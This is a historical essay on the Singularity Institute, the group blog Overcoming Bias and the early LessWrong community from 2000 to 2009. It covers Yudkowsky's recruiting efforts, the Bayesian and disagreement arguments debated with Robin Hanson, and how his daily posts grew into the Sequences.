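# Overcoming Bias and the founding of LessWrong, 2006–2009

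## The Singularity Institute's search for researchers before 2006

Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment and how to correct them, opened in November 2006. LessWrong, a community website, grew out of it in early 2009. Both owe their reputation largely to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher with no university post, who wrote several hundred essays for the blog between those dates. The essays, which readers now call the Sequences, cover probability theory, the psychology of judgment and a fair amount of philosophy. Yudkowsky also used them to argue that a machine much more capable than people would be dangerous unless its makers first solved a difficult research problem.

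He wrote them as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The institute had taken nearly four years to find a second researcher. Its reasons for hiring so few people partly explain why someone who wanted to build an AI began writing about how to think.

### Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion

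Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the institute in Atlanta on 22 July 2000. They had met on a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. These details come from Wikipedia's article on the institute, which a blog copied under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article seems to have been written by a supporter, which makes its praise less reliable than its dates.

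The founders believed that within a few decades people could build a "seed AI", a program intelligent enough to improve its own design without help. Each improvement would make the program better at improving itself further. The statistician I. J. Good had called this process an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky explains on his personal website. The founders reasoned that if it happened, the result for humanity would depend heavily on how the first such program was built, because nobody could correct it afterwards. They called the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, and whatever followed from it, the "Singularity".

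The Singularity Institute called the outcome it wanted Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent. He insisted that a machine would have no complex human tendencies except those its programmers put there. It would not rebel out of wounded pride or feel sorry for anyone by default, so its programmers would have to design benevolence into it.

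At first the institute was in a hurry. Two months before its founding, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a design for a seed AI in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." In a note to his *Plan to Singularity*, he added that the new design might let a private research team build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. In July 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for building seed AI.

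The institute dropped Flare within a year. According to the Wikipedia article, its analysts had decided that inventing a language for the problem only showed ignorance of the problem's theoretical foundations. That decision is the best evidence for placing Yudkowsky's change of view around 2002. He described the change in autobiographical posts in 2008, and on his website he asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

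The change was probably less clear-cut than a single date suggests. The institute had some concern for safety from the start. In *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Atkins (2000) assured a worried correspondent that it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection instead of designing them. In the spring of 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) was still publishing a theory of how a mind works, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which described five levels from code up to deliberation. By May 2004 the order of work had changed. The Singularity Institute told donors in its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), that the theory of Friendly AI had to be "sufficiently complete" before the AI project could responsibly begin. The first major donor had pledged $2,000, and all the money from the appeal was to go towards a subsistence salary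 for Yudkowsky while he worked on the theory.

### The page for would-be programmers

The institute nevertheless expected to need programmers one day, and Yudkowsky wrote a web page for people who hoped to join, "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer". The software engineer Jeff Kaufman quotes several passages from it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*. Yudkowsky wrote that the team would probably work in Java and that some basic cognitive science might be very helpful. But he mainly wanted "the best True Hackers we can find", meaning exceptionally talented programmers. He gave little weight to formal credentials and was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one.

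Yudkowsky told readers that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He said the people the institute would end up hiring did not need to read it to the end, because they could work out the rest from a hint. Taken literally, this leaves almost no one for the page to recruit. The page is a filter, and in the passages Kaufman quotes, Yudkowsky does not offer to train anyone who fails to pass it.

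Kaufman dates the page to 2003, but according to the Wikipedia article the institute released "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer" in June 2004, perhaps as a revised version under a new title. At the same time the institute announced its second researcher, a British software engineer named Michael Wilson. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, forwarded a discussion of AI design from a mailing list whose name strongly suggests that other people also wanted to work on seed AI. In that discussion, Wilson doubted that a large programming team would be of much value.

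It is hard to say how far a lack of able people explains the institute's shortage of researchers, because the institute set an extreme standard and had very little money. A fundraising drive from July to October 2004 raised $35,000. A richer organisation with the same standard might also have hired few people, but the institute never had enough money to test this.

### SL4

Most of the people who might have joined were on SL4, the mailing list Yudkowsky ran for discussing the Singularity. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much future technology a person could contemplate calmly. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky explained that someone at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He complained that people were using the scale to describe what fascinated them instead.

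The list drew technologists, transhumanists and critics. Greg A, who posted *Re: washington post article* (2000), was the chief executive of a small technology company. Ben Goertzel, who had his own AI project, also posted there. According to *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001), members were debating an open-source seed AI, the public's likely reaction to the Singularity and how the institute should handle the press in the spring of 2001. A longer quarrel began when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard attacked the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI. Hibbard recalls in *SIAI critique* that Goertzel thought much of the disagreement was about how quickly the Singularity would develop. Hibbard, who wanted enforceable regulation of AI, came to think that his opponents held the general public in contempt.

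Yudkowsky seems to have found the list disappointing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, he often expressed annoyance that the people he argued with could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and went largely quiet on the list to do research. When the research also went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills it required, hoping to create a culture that would keep producing researchers without him. This account is plausible, but the wiki's editors wrote it in or after 2016. LessWrong's current history page repeats the passage almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence.

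### Bayes' theorem and the mammogram

Bayesian reasoning means using Bayes' theorem to revise the probability of a belief when new evidence arrives. Yudkowsky wrote a long introduction to it for the web, *Bayes' Theorem*, whose jokes about the file-sharing service Kazaa date it to the early 2000s. It opens with a medical problem that psychologists had already given to doctors.

Suppose that 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of the women who do not. If one of these women has a positive mammogram, how likely is she to have cancer?

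Most doctors answer between 70% and 80%. Counting people gives the right figure. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 test positive as well. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real cases, or 7.8%. As a formula:

P(cancer given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The 1% is the prior probability, the estimate before the test, and the 7.8% is the posterior, the estimate after it. The usual mistake is to ignore the prior and answer with something close to 80%. Yudkowsky's next example shows that a positive result is evidence of cancer only if the test is positive at different rates for women with and without it. If a mammogram were also positive for 80% of healthy women, a positive result would leave the probability at 1%.

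About 15% of doctors solve the problem as first stated. When researchers gave them the same facts as counts of women, in the most helpful wording, 46% did. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to write a gentler explanation, and he reported from his own attempts at teaching that the existing ones were too abstract. He also wrote that people find the method hard to learn even with a tutor, and that trained professionals and novices alike forget it quickly afterwards.

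### Biases and the end of the world

By 2006 Yudkowsky had connected this interest in error with his worry about extinction. Earlier that year he had sent SL4 and seven other addresses drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Yudkowsky, *Two draft papers*). One chapter was about AI. The other was *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), which he revised that August. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, the year given on the web copy of the biases chapter (Yudkowsky, 2007).

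A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment. The psychologists whose experiments Yudkowsky reviews trace many such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give good answers quickly but sometimes fail in predictable ways. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate how often rare causes of death reported in newspapers kill people. Yudkowsky argues that people will tend to underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody has an example of it to remember.

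Yudkowsky treats nine other errors the same way. In one experiment, people answered factual questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer, but the answer fell outside the range 42.6% of the time. An expert who calls a catastrophe impossible may be making the same mistake. In another experiment, three groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds. If people's concern does not grow with the number of birds, it is unlikely to grow with the number of people. He applies these findings to existential risk by analogy, and concedes that there was not yet any experimental literature on how people think about such risks.

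He includes himself among the cases. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, which he now called "complete gibberish". AI had not worried him at all then, because he expected such large benefits from it. That fits another bias he describes, assuming that whatever seems good must also be safe. He had learned of this research only by chance, from a casual remark online. He thought that someone should have warned him, and wrote that "there should be a curriculum for people like ourselves".

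The chapter's evidence on whether a curriculum would work is mixed. Feedback and a long explanation of overconfidence cut the share of one group's ranges that missed the right answer from 34% to 19%, but the target was 2%. Telling mock jurors to guard against hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome had been predictable all along, made no difference to their verdicts. Yudkowsky also warned that readers who learn the names of biases and look for them only in other people's arguments end up slower to change their minds.

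### The later account against the earlier texts

Older documents support the LessWrong Wiki on several points. Yudkowsky had tried to teach Bayesian reasoning and found it difficult, and in 2004 he was living on donations so that he could work on theory. The wiki dates the start of the mailing list to "around 2001", but Greg A answered a message on it in March 2000, so that date is at least a year late.

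The larger differences concern motive. In the wiki's version, Yudkowsky blames the people he was arguing with, while in the Bayes essay he blames bad explanations and the human mind in general, and his remedy is to explain better. Hibbard's complaint about contempt slightly supports the wiki's version, but he was an opponent in the quarrel, and he described contempt for the public, not for members of the list.

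Evidence of a plan to train AI safety researchers is even harder to find before 2006. In the 2004 newsletter, the Institute asked donors to support one theorist. On the recruiting page, Yudkowsky looked for people who already thought as he did, which is nearly the opposite of planning to teach them. The closest match is the curriculum he called for in 2006, but he meant it for anyone who has to judge a threat to humanity, including physicists on committees about physics disasters and biologists worried about engineered viruses, and AI was one of several such threats. His later explanations of why he blogged, like the wiki, date from after the audience existed, so they are weaker evidence of what he intended in August 2006, when he finished the draft, less than three months before Overcoming Bias opened.

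## Overcoming Bias as a group blog, November 2006 to July 2007

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, opened Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2006 with a short post, "How To Join". The LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* and Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* both give this date. Hanson wrote that human minds tend towards overconfidence and wishful thinking, and towards believing that they have already corrected for both. He wanted people on the blog to spend a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on how to be less biased in general.

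Yudkowsky wrote for the blog from its first week, but it was Hanson's project. It grew out of the question of why honest people go on disagreeing, which Hanson had already written papers about.

### The theorem on disagreement

Before he became an economist, Hanson spent nine years researching AI, Bayesian statistics and hypertext, partly at Lockheed and NASA. He received tenure in 2005. In a short autobiography that the blogger Chris Masse republished as *Robin Hanson*, he says that tenure allowed him to start blogging.

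Hanson chose his first big project as a tenured professor by polling friends, family and associates (Econlib, 2005). He sent them ten options and turned the 56 replies into scores between zero and one. Under all four weightings he tried, a book on disagreement scored slightly higher than a book on "idea futures", now better known as prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as forecasts. Masse, one of the people polled, complained in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery* that Hanson had told everyone in the poll that he already planned to write the disagreement book. Masse treated the new blog as a follow-up to that choice.

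The book was to expand "Are Disagreements Honest?", a paper Hanson had written with the economist Tyler Cowen. The paper builds on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem, each on different private evidence. If their resulting estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal.

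A small example shows how this can happen without anyone revealing their evidence. A coin toss decides which of two urns stands on a table. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn are red and the rest are blue, while the other urn has the opposite mix. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. Ann's is red, so she gives the mostly red urn a probability of 2/3. Ben's is blue, so he gives it 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers, but each can work out from the number which colour the other drew, and both move to 1/2. If both had drawn red, both would have said 2/3 and then moved up together:

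P(mostly red urn given two red draws) = (2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 4/5

The general proof averages each person's estimate over all the situations that Ann and Ben's common knowledge leaves open. In every one of them, Ann's private evidence must lead her to the same number, p, because otherwise her estimate would not be common knowledge. Her average is therefore also p. By the same argument, Ben's average is his own number, q. Both averages are over the same situations with the same prior, so p equals q.

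Real people hear each other's opinions and go on disagreeing for years, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. They may start from different priors, reason badly, or say things they do not quite believe. Hanson's research interests included self-deception in disagreement, and he thought people were too ready to discount anyone who disagreed with them. In August 2007 the economist Arnold Kling summarised a talk in which Hanson argued that people with a cause should work on their own bias before working for the cause, because those who disagree with them are usually "more right than you think they are" (Econlib (2007)). Neither Kling nor Cowen accepted the argument. One of Kling's readers objected that only people with reasonable causes would follow the advice, which would leave campaigning to people with unreasonable ones.

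Yudkowsky had disagreed with Hanson about this since December 2006. In "The Modesty Argument" he disputed the claim that two honest Bayesians who disagree should both move to the average of their opinions. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, he answered that someone who did this with a creationist would end up less rational, and that people who accepted the argument ignored it when they made their own plans. The theorem does not require averaging, as the two red balls show, and it does not cover an opponent who reasons badly. But almost anyone can claim that their opponent reasons badly, and Hanson was worried about that habit. Nicholas Shackel, who also wrote for the blog, had suggested a few days earlier that some disagreements are reasonable because people have evidence they cannot put into words.

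In "The Error of Crowds", Yudkowsky (2007) criticized a statistical argument for averaging people's guesses. If two guesses are too high by 1 and by 3, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The averaged guess is too high by 2, so its squared error is 4, which is better. But if the penalty is the square root of the error, the two guesses have an average penalty of about 1.37 and the averaged guess has a penalty of 1.41, which is worse. Yudkowsky concluded that the benefit came from the choice of penalty and was not a general reason to defer to other people.

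### The sponsor, the authors and the rules

The Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group that Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford University in 2005, backed the blog. A blog about bias suited the institute because one of its early interests was how to think well about very uncertain questions. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts the blog as part of the institute's outreach and says the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director in those years. Sandberg worked at the institute and was one of the blog's first authors.

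Hanson became a research associate of the institute around the time the blog opened. His first post included a disclaimer that neither the institute nor the university endorsed the authors' opinions. According to the *About* page of Overcoming Bias, written years later, none of the organisations supporting the blog paid anyone to write for it.

Rice copies a list of 21 contributors from one of the earliest snapshots of the site. The list includes philosophers such as Bostrom and Michael Huemer, economists such as Hanson and Justin Wolfers, and transhumanists such as the programmer Hal Finney. Bostrom and Hanson were also transhumanists. Bostrom was already editing the book for which Yudkowsky had written his chapters on AI and on bias.

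The list probably changed quickly. Masse's launch notice names only 14 authors, five of them from the field of prediction markets, and the list of 21 omits Adrian Tschoegl, who posted on 14 December.

Would-be authors had to email a link to a thoughtful essay to Hanson's university address. Hanson wrote that "we" were selective about who could post and moderated the posts, so he may have shared these decisions with others. Anyone could comment on most posts, provided the comments were polite, on topic and not very long. Of the 48 early posts on the LessWrong Wiki's list, which stops at 14 December, Hanson wrote 24, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five.

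Hanson preferred to call the site a "forum", which to him suggested authors talking mainly to each other while others listened or joined in. *Contributors*, an unsigned notice probably written by Hanson, soon asked authors to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience and, ideally, to fit each post on one screen. The writer feared that most readers would leave if they saw mainly technical discussion of Bayesian theory. A reply to the notice recommends splitting a difficult idea across several posts, which is how Yudkowsky later wrote most of the Sequences.

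### Rationality as a skill

Yudkowsky's first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", appeared on 22 November. He compared rationality to a martial art, which does not require unusual muscles because anyone with a working hand can learn to make a fist. He thought people of ordinary intelligence could likewise learn to use the brains they have. Psychologists had recently discovered a great deal about how people go wrong, and probability theory offered a standard for how they should reason, but he thought there was still no set of techniques that one person could teach another.

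He also gave a reason why nobody had opened schools for this. A Tae Kwon Do student can prove her progress by breaking a board, and her teacher can see whether she is holding her fist correctly, but nobody can inspect a train of thought that way. He returned to the difficulty in spring 2007, in "Debiasing as Non-Self-Destruction". If training mostly saves people from stupid mistakes, such as buying lottery tickets or joining cults, its benefits are things that never happen. That makes the idea of a trainable skill hard to test. The experiments he had reviewed in 2006 gave it only partial support, since training had reduced overconfidence without removing it.

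GreaterWrong (2006), a site that mirrors LessWrong's archive, has seven posts by Yudkowsky from the last six weeks of 2006. One is a story about an underground society whose factions disagree about whether the sky is blue or green. It describes what the citizens do when they finally see the sky. In another post, Yudkowsky argues that a person who says "I don't know" should still have probabilities in mind.

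Yudkowsky wrote about forty more posts in the first half of 2007. Some reuse material from his chapter on biases. "Scope Insensitivity" returns to the example of the drowning birds, and "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People" repeats his warning about readers who find errors only in other people's arguments. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer" he advised anyone teaching rationality to take political examples from the distant past, because people treat arguments about current politics as soldiers for their own side.

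### Institutions and individuals

Hanson was more interested in why groups do not want the truth. In a 2005 post he had retold a story from Dava Sobel's book *Longitude* about an English admiral whose fleet had lost its position in cloudy weather. A sailor who had kept his own reckoning warned the officers of the danger. The admiral had him hanged for mutiny, even though everyone on board had an interest in knowing where they were. The fleet then struck the Scilly Isles and about two thousand men died. Hanson had noticed a milder form of this while advising companies on prediction markets, when managers were often surprisingly uninterested in better forecasts. He returned to the theme in December 2006 with "Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers", which discussed evidence that bosses take an accurate estimate as a sign of incompetence.

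If that is the problem, training the sailor does not help much, because he was already right. The remedy has to reward people for being accurate, as a prediction market does by paying them. Yudkowsky was writing for the person making the judgment. In "Tsuyoku Naritai!", Japanese for "I want to become stronger", he told readers to study their flaws to remove them, and to take no pride in merely admitting them.

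Hanson proposed a shop that would sell products the government would otherwise ban. Yudkowsky replied that it would probably kill at least one foolish but innocent person. He was surprised when readers assumed that he opposed the shop. In "Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided", he used the discussion as a lesson in how to think about institutions, explaining that a good policy can have terrible consequences.

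The difference was one of emphasis. The blog's statement of purpose, as the reader nameandnature (2008) quotes it, included the idea that people might work around their errors themselves "or build social structures for smarter groups". A seven-step case for the project, apparently Hanson's, also included changes to both habits of thought and institutions (Econlib (2007)).

The blog's authors defined bias differently. Within the first week Bostrom called it a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs in one direction. Hanson preferred "cheaply avoidable error", an economist's definition that excludes mistakes that would take too many resources to prevent. Yudkowsky meant obstacles to truth that come from the structure of the human mind rather than from a lack of information, but he thought the definition mattered little.

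Tschoegl, a former infantry officer, argued in March 2007 that some biases are useful. For example, a soldier walking through a wood towards a point on a road should aim well to the left of it, so that when he reaches the road he knows to turn right. Kling objected that someone who makes many biased guesses and learns from the results may get closer to the truth than someone who makes one unbiased guess. The only bias that really worried him was confirmation bias, which makes people read bad results as good ones.

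### First notices in other blogs

*Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a blog post published three days after the launch, is the earliest dated notice of Overcoming Bias. It named Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky, and presented the blog as the work of transhumanist thinkers. Hanson's own announcement did not mention transhumanism.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, quoted Yudkowsky on the blog EconLog on 28 March 2007, probably for the first time, according to Rice. The passage, in Econlib (2007), is about taking pride in admitting one's biases and evidently comes from "Tsuyoku Naritai!". It begins with a joke in which a rabbi and a cantor cry out on Yom Kippur that they are nothing before God, and the rabbi then mocks the janitor for claiming to be nothing too.

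Caplan had picked out a piece of moral advice that didn't mention AI. One of his readers liked the joke. Another asked whether Overcoming Bias had ever defined "bias", and was still asking in August.

### AI in the early posts

None of the founding documents describes the blog as a way to find AI researchers. Hanson's first post is about correcting beliefs. The notice to contributors mentions attracting readers to "our cause" and forming a community, but the cause is overcoming bias. In his first post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had learned what he knew of rationality by working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, but he did not invite readers to join that work.

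The evidence for Yudkowsky's later posts is weaker because it comes mainly from the LessWrong Wiki's summaries, which may omit passing remarks. "You Are Not Hiring the Top 1%" is about a statistical mistake, though its title could suggest a recruiting post for the Singularity Institute, which wanted exceptional programmers. A company that hires one applicant in 200 may think it has found the top 1% of programmers, but the worst programmers apply for many more jobs and so are overrepresented among applicants. In another post, Yudkowsky listed the Singularity, cryonics and nanotechnology as more plausible hopes against death than an afterlife.

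Readers could still find out what he did for a living. By August 2007 a commenter named Hollerith was addressing him as the leader of a project that, if it succeeded, would make irreversible decisions for the entire future. Another reader, Matthew C, wrote on Econlib that he had stopped reading Overcoming Bias because that comment and the replies to it reminded him of "cultic messianic thinking".

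## The daily essays and their assembly into the Sequences, from August 2007

In August 2007 Yudkowsky decided to write a post for Overcoming Bias every day. Over the previous eight months he had written about six a month. He wrote most of the Sequences in the period that followed, and the daily deadline helps explain their length, their dependence on one another and the trouble newcomers had catching up.

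### A post a day

On his website, Yudkowsky (2008) says he suspected he could write faster if he had to publish daily, and he calls the experiment "a smashing success". He dates it from August 2007 to May 2009. The copyright notice is from 2008, so he must have added the end date later.

The number of posts fits this account, at least for the first year. In April 2009 a reader, Zahra (2009), numbered Yudkowsky's posts in order of publication. The post from 28 July 2007 is number 53 and the one from 28 July 2008 is number 431, which makes 378 posts in a year. Not all of them are essays. Eleven are collections of quotations, and one invites readers to dinner in Millbrae, California. The archive's timestamps, listed beside Yudkowsky's *Positive Bias* (2007), show the effect of the deadline. In California time, the eight posts from "Hindsight bias" to "Fake Causality" appeared one a day from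 16 to 23 August, four of them after eight in the evening.

Yudkowsky explained his daily posting while it was still new, in *Why I'm Blooking* (Yudkowsky, 2007), published on 15 September in answer to a commenter who had asked why he was posting. He said he suffered from "writer's molasses": he had plenty of ideas for papers and could write most emails about as fast as he could type, but each paper took him four months of full-time work. He suspected that when writing papers he kept rereading and adjusting old sentences instead of writing new ones. The science fiction author James Hogan had told him about being more productive on a typewriter than on a word processor, because the typewriter prevented tinkering before the second draft. A daily deadline had much the same effect on Yudkowsky. He watched the clock, tried to finish in an hour, or three hours, and began to feel that he had to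 get the post out instead of perfecting it.

Near the end of August he also had to prepare two talks for the Singularity Summit, a conference on 8 and 9 September. He believed from experience that he could not write the talks and keep up the blog, but he tried anyway. He lost sleep and skipped exercise, but he did keep up the blog, judging by the thirteen new posts on Zahra's list between 2 and 15 September.

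Yudkowsky meant the posts to become a book. He called publishing them first "blooking", from "blook", a book edited from blog posts. He was generating raw material and collecting feedback, but he did not promise ever to edit the material into chapters. One reader warned him that writing this way had produced the economist Tyler Cowen's latest book, which the reader considered by far Cowen's worst. Another replied that the method had worked for the linguists of Language Log.

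In this post, written about six weeks into the daily essays, Yudkowsky gives his slow writing and the book as his reasons for blogging. He does not explain what he wanted the book to achieve. He mentions the Summit, so readers could tell he was interested in AI, but he does not say that the book should bring anyone into AI research, though he may have hoped it would.

### From a falling tree to a teacher's password

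Yudkowsky typically opened an essay with a story or an experiment, drew one idea from it and gave the idea a memorable name. In later essays he used the name and linked back to the original explanation. Most of the August posts take one to four minutes to read. Three essays from 28 July, 20 August and 22 August show how he built an argument in instalments.

*Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with two people arguing about whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. One says yes, because the air vibrates, and the other says no, because no brain processes the vibrations. If they had left a sound recorder beside the tree, both would expect to hear the same thing when they played it back. No observation could settle their argument, because they expect to observe the same things.

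Yudkowsky does not conclude that people should believe only in what they can see. His next example is a bowling ball dropped from a building 120 metres tall. Nobody sees the number 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second per second, but anyone who believes it can work out how long the ball will fall:

t = √(2 × 120 / 9.8) ≈ 4.9 seconds

If a clock's second hand points to 12 when the ball is dropped, the hand will point to 1 when the ball crashes. The belief about gravity "pays rent" by letting its holder predict where the hand will be.

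He contrasts this with a student whose English professor teaches that the writer Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", as shown by his "alienated resublimation", and that alienated resublimation is a mark of retropositional writers. (The example has changed since 2007. In a summary that readers reposted in 2011, *[SEQ RERUN] Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, the writer is a "post-utopian".) The student can pass a quiz on Wilkinsen with no idea what to expect from his books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating", because they connect only to each other. He advises readers to ask what a belief predicts, or better still what it rules out, and to discard it if the answer is nothing.

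*Fake Explanations* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies this test to explanations. An instructor shows physics students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. They find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. When asked why, one student suggests air currents and another suggests strange metals. The instructor had turned the plate around before they came in. Yudkowsky took the story from a collection of science jokes, so it is an illustration and not evidence about students.

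Yudkowsky imagines a student who stammers that it might be because of heat conduction. Heat conduction should make the near side of the plate warmer. If the student would give the same answer when the near side is cool, he would give it whatever he felt, and we learn nothing about the plate from hearing it. The same reasoning applies to a mammogram that is positive equally often with and without cancer. Yudkowsky thinks the student might as well have said "magic", and that his worse mistake was believing he was doing physics because he used its vocabulary.

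Some commenters defended the student. One argued that a pupil who says "I don't know" cannot give the right answer, so he should think of every hypothesis he can and offer the most likely one. Someone, probably Yudkowsky, replied that a lucky guess gets the pupil only a string of words, "like guessing the passphrase to the teacher's login". The next essay in the chain, *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (Yudkowsky, 2007), appeared about thirty hours after "Fake Explanations", so its title may well have come from this exchange.

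"Guessing the Teacher's Password" opens with Yudkowsky at nine, proud of knowing from popular physics books that light was waves. Years later, he spent three days, on and off, thinking about the wave equation and realised that as a child he had had no idea what a physicist meant by "wave". The essay then returns to the student trying to explain the plate. The teacher has used the phrases "heat convection", "heat conduction" and "radiant heat" this term, and the student picks one in the hope of a gold star, which Yudkowsky describes as guessing a password rather than proposing a hypothesis about the plate.

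The third essay takes its standard from the first and the example of the plate from the second. It adds that schools cause the problem by rewarding pupils for the right words. As a remedy, it describes a better student, who would ask what "heat conduction" means, work out what the equation predicts, notice that this is the opposite of what he felt, and perhaps hold a match to the plate to see where the heat goes.

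Yudkowsky's account of the cause is less convincing than his remedy, because he also writes that people think this way "by default" and that humanity did so for thousands of years. Schools can hardly have started the habit, then, though they may make it worse. One reader pointed out that children learn language by copying words before they understand them, and that a teacher who says "light is arglebargle" may be about to explain arglebargle. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by accepting that a phrase could be a first step towards an answer, provided the student did not mistake it for the answer.

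At least one reader applied the lesson to his own understanding of gravity. He wrote in a comment on "Why I'm Blooking" that he had thought he understood gravity because he knew it was the curvature of space-time, but now saw that the phrase did not let him predict anything. He had bought two textbooks to learn the mathematics.

The essays' names stayed in use. By October 2009 the LessWrong wiki had an entry for guessing the teacher's password, and editors discuss its wording in *Talk:Guessing the teacher's password* (2009). The site also has a topic page called *Anticipated Experiences*, and in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* the organisers of a local meetup describe the essay of that name as one of the most used lessons of the Sequences. A month before the wiki discussion, someone linked to the password essay in *The problem with school* (2009), a thread on a fantasy webcomic's forum, and asked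 for solutions. The first person to answer suggested letting school "go to hell in a handbasket", treating the essay as a complaint about schools, although Yudkowsky had wanted readers to notice when they were guessing passwords themselves.

### The order of the series

Yudkowsky often spent several days on one finding. The dates listed beside *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (Yudkowsky, 2007) show that between 17 and 20 September 2007 he published two posts on why people underestimate how long their projects will take, then three on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. One of the three described how psychologists had answered objections to the experiments on the fallacy.

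Longer runs of essays became the series that readers know. The table lists the main series in roughly the order Yudkowsky wrote them, with the number of entries each has in LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, an index of the essays as they stood before the 2015 book. A few essays appear in more than one series.

| Series | Main period | Entries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions | July–September 2007 | 29 | Beliefs and explanations that predict nothing |
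| How to Actually Change Your Mind | September 2007–January 2008 | 100 | Rationalization, politics, cults and admitting error |
| The Simple Math of Evolution | November 2007 | 9 | What natural selection can and cannot produce |
| A Human's Guide to Words | February–March 2008 | 28 | How definitions and categories mislead |
| Reductionism | March–April 2008 | 39 | How ordinary things, including minds, consist of physics |
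| Quantum Physics | April–June 2008 | 55 | Quantum mechanics, and what it implies about scientific method |
| Metaethics | June–August 2008 | 38 | What people mean by "right" |
| Yudkowsky's Coming of Age | September–October 2008 | 14 | How he changed his mind about AI |
| Ethical Injunctions | October 2008 | 8 | Why a person should keep some moral rules without exception |
| Fun Theory | December 2008–January 2009 | 26 | What would make a far better future worth living in |
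| The Craft and the Community | March–April 2009 | 31 | How people could practise rationality in groups |

The periods are approximate because he kept returning to old subjects. "How to Actually Change Your Mind" has eight parts, and its essays range from one of his first posts in 2006, on humility, to posts from 2009. "Map and Territory", which comes first in the index, combines a few short essays on evidence with two longer pieces from his own website, one of them the introduction to Bayes' theorem, and was never a run of consecutive posts. Several series with other headings also contain arguments about AI. By LessWrong's estimate, only about half of the essays from 2006 to 2009 belong to any named sequence.

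### The graph and the backlog

Yudkowsky increasingly linked his essays to one another. At least twenty of his posts up to April 2009 link back to "Making Beliefs Pay Rent", including posts on the meaning of words, quantum mechanics and ethics, and one of the last in "The Craft and the Community". He also began many posts with notes such as "Followup to", which listed the earlier posts a reader needed.

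In June 2008 he published a map of these notes in *Eliezer's Post Dependencies; Book Notification; Graphic Designer Wanted* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A reader, Andrew Hay, had written a program that drew each post as a point and each note as an arrow. One version showed every post, and the other showed only those with dependencies. A commenter worked out what the colours meant: black for "Followup to", blue for an earlier post in the same series, green for a continuation and cyan for a prerequisite. Another commenter proposed removing arrows that repeated a longer path, but someone answered that they were useful because they showed where an essay returned to an earlier point.

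The graph left out ordinary links in the text, so it understated how much the essays relied on each other. Even without those links, it was hard to use. Hay could not fit the larger version into a reasonable width, and a reader who had tried to chart every dependency said each attempt crashed his software. A Finnish blogger linked to the graph the same day in *Kaikki linkittyy yhteen* ("Everything links together", 2008) and described the posts as material for Yudkowsky's coming book on rationality.

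The design worked well for people who read every day, because each post was short and the previous one was still fresh. In "Fake Explanations" Yudkowsky writes that "we all know by this point" that a person who can explain any outcome equally well knows nothing. Readers who had followed the 21 posts since "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" probably did know this, but a newcomer had to take it on trust or go back and read the earlier posts.

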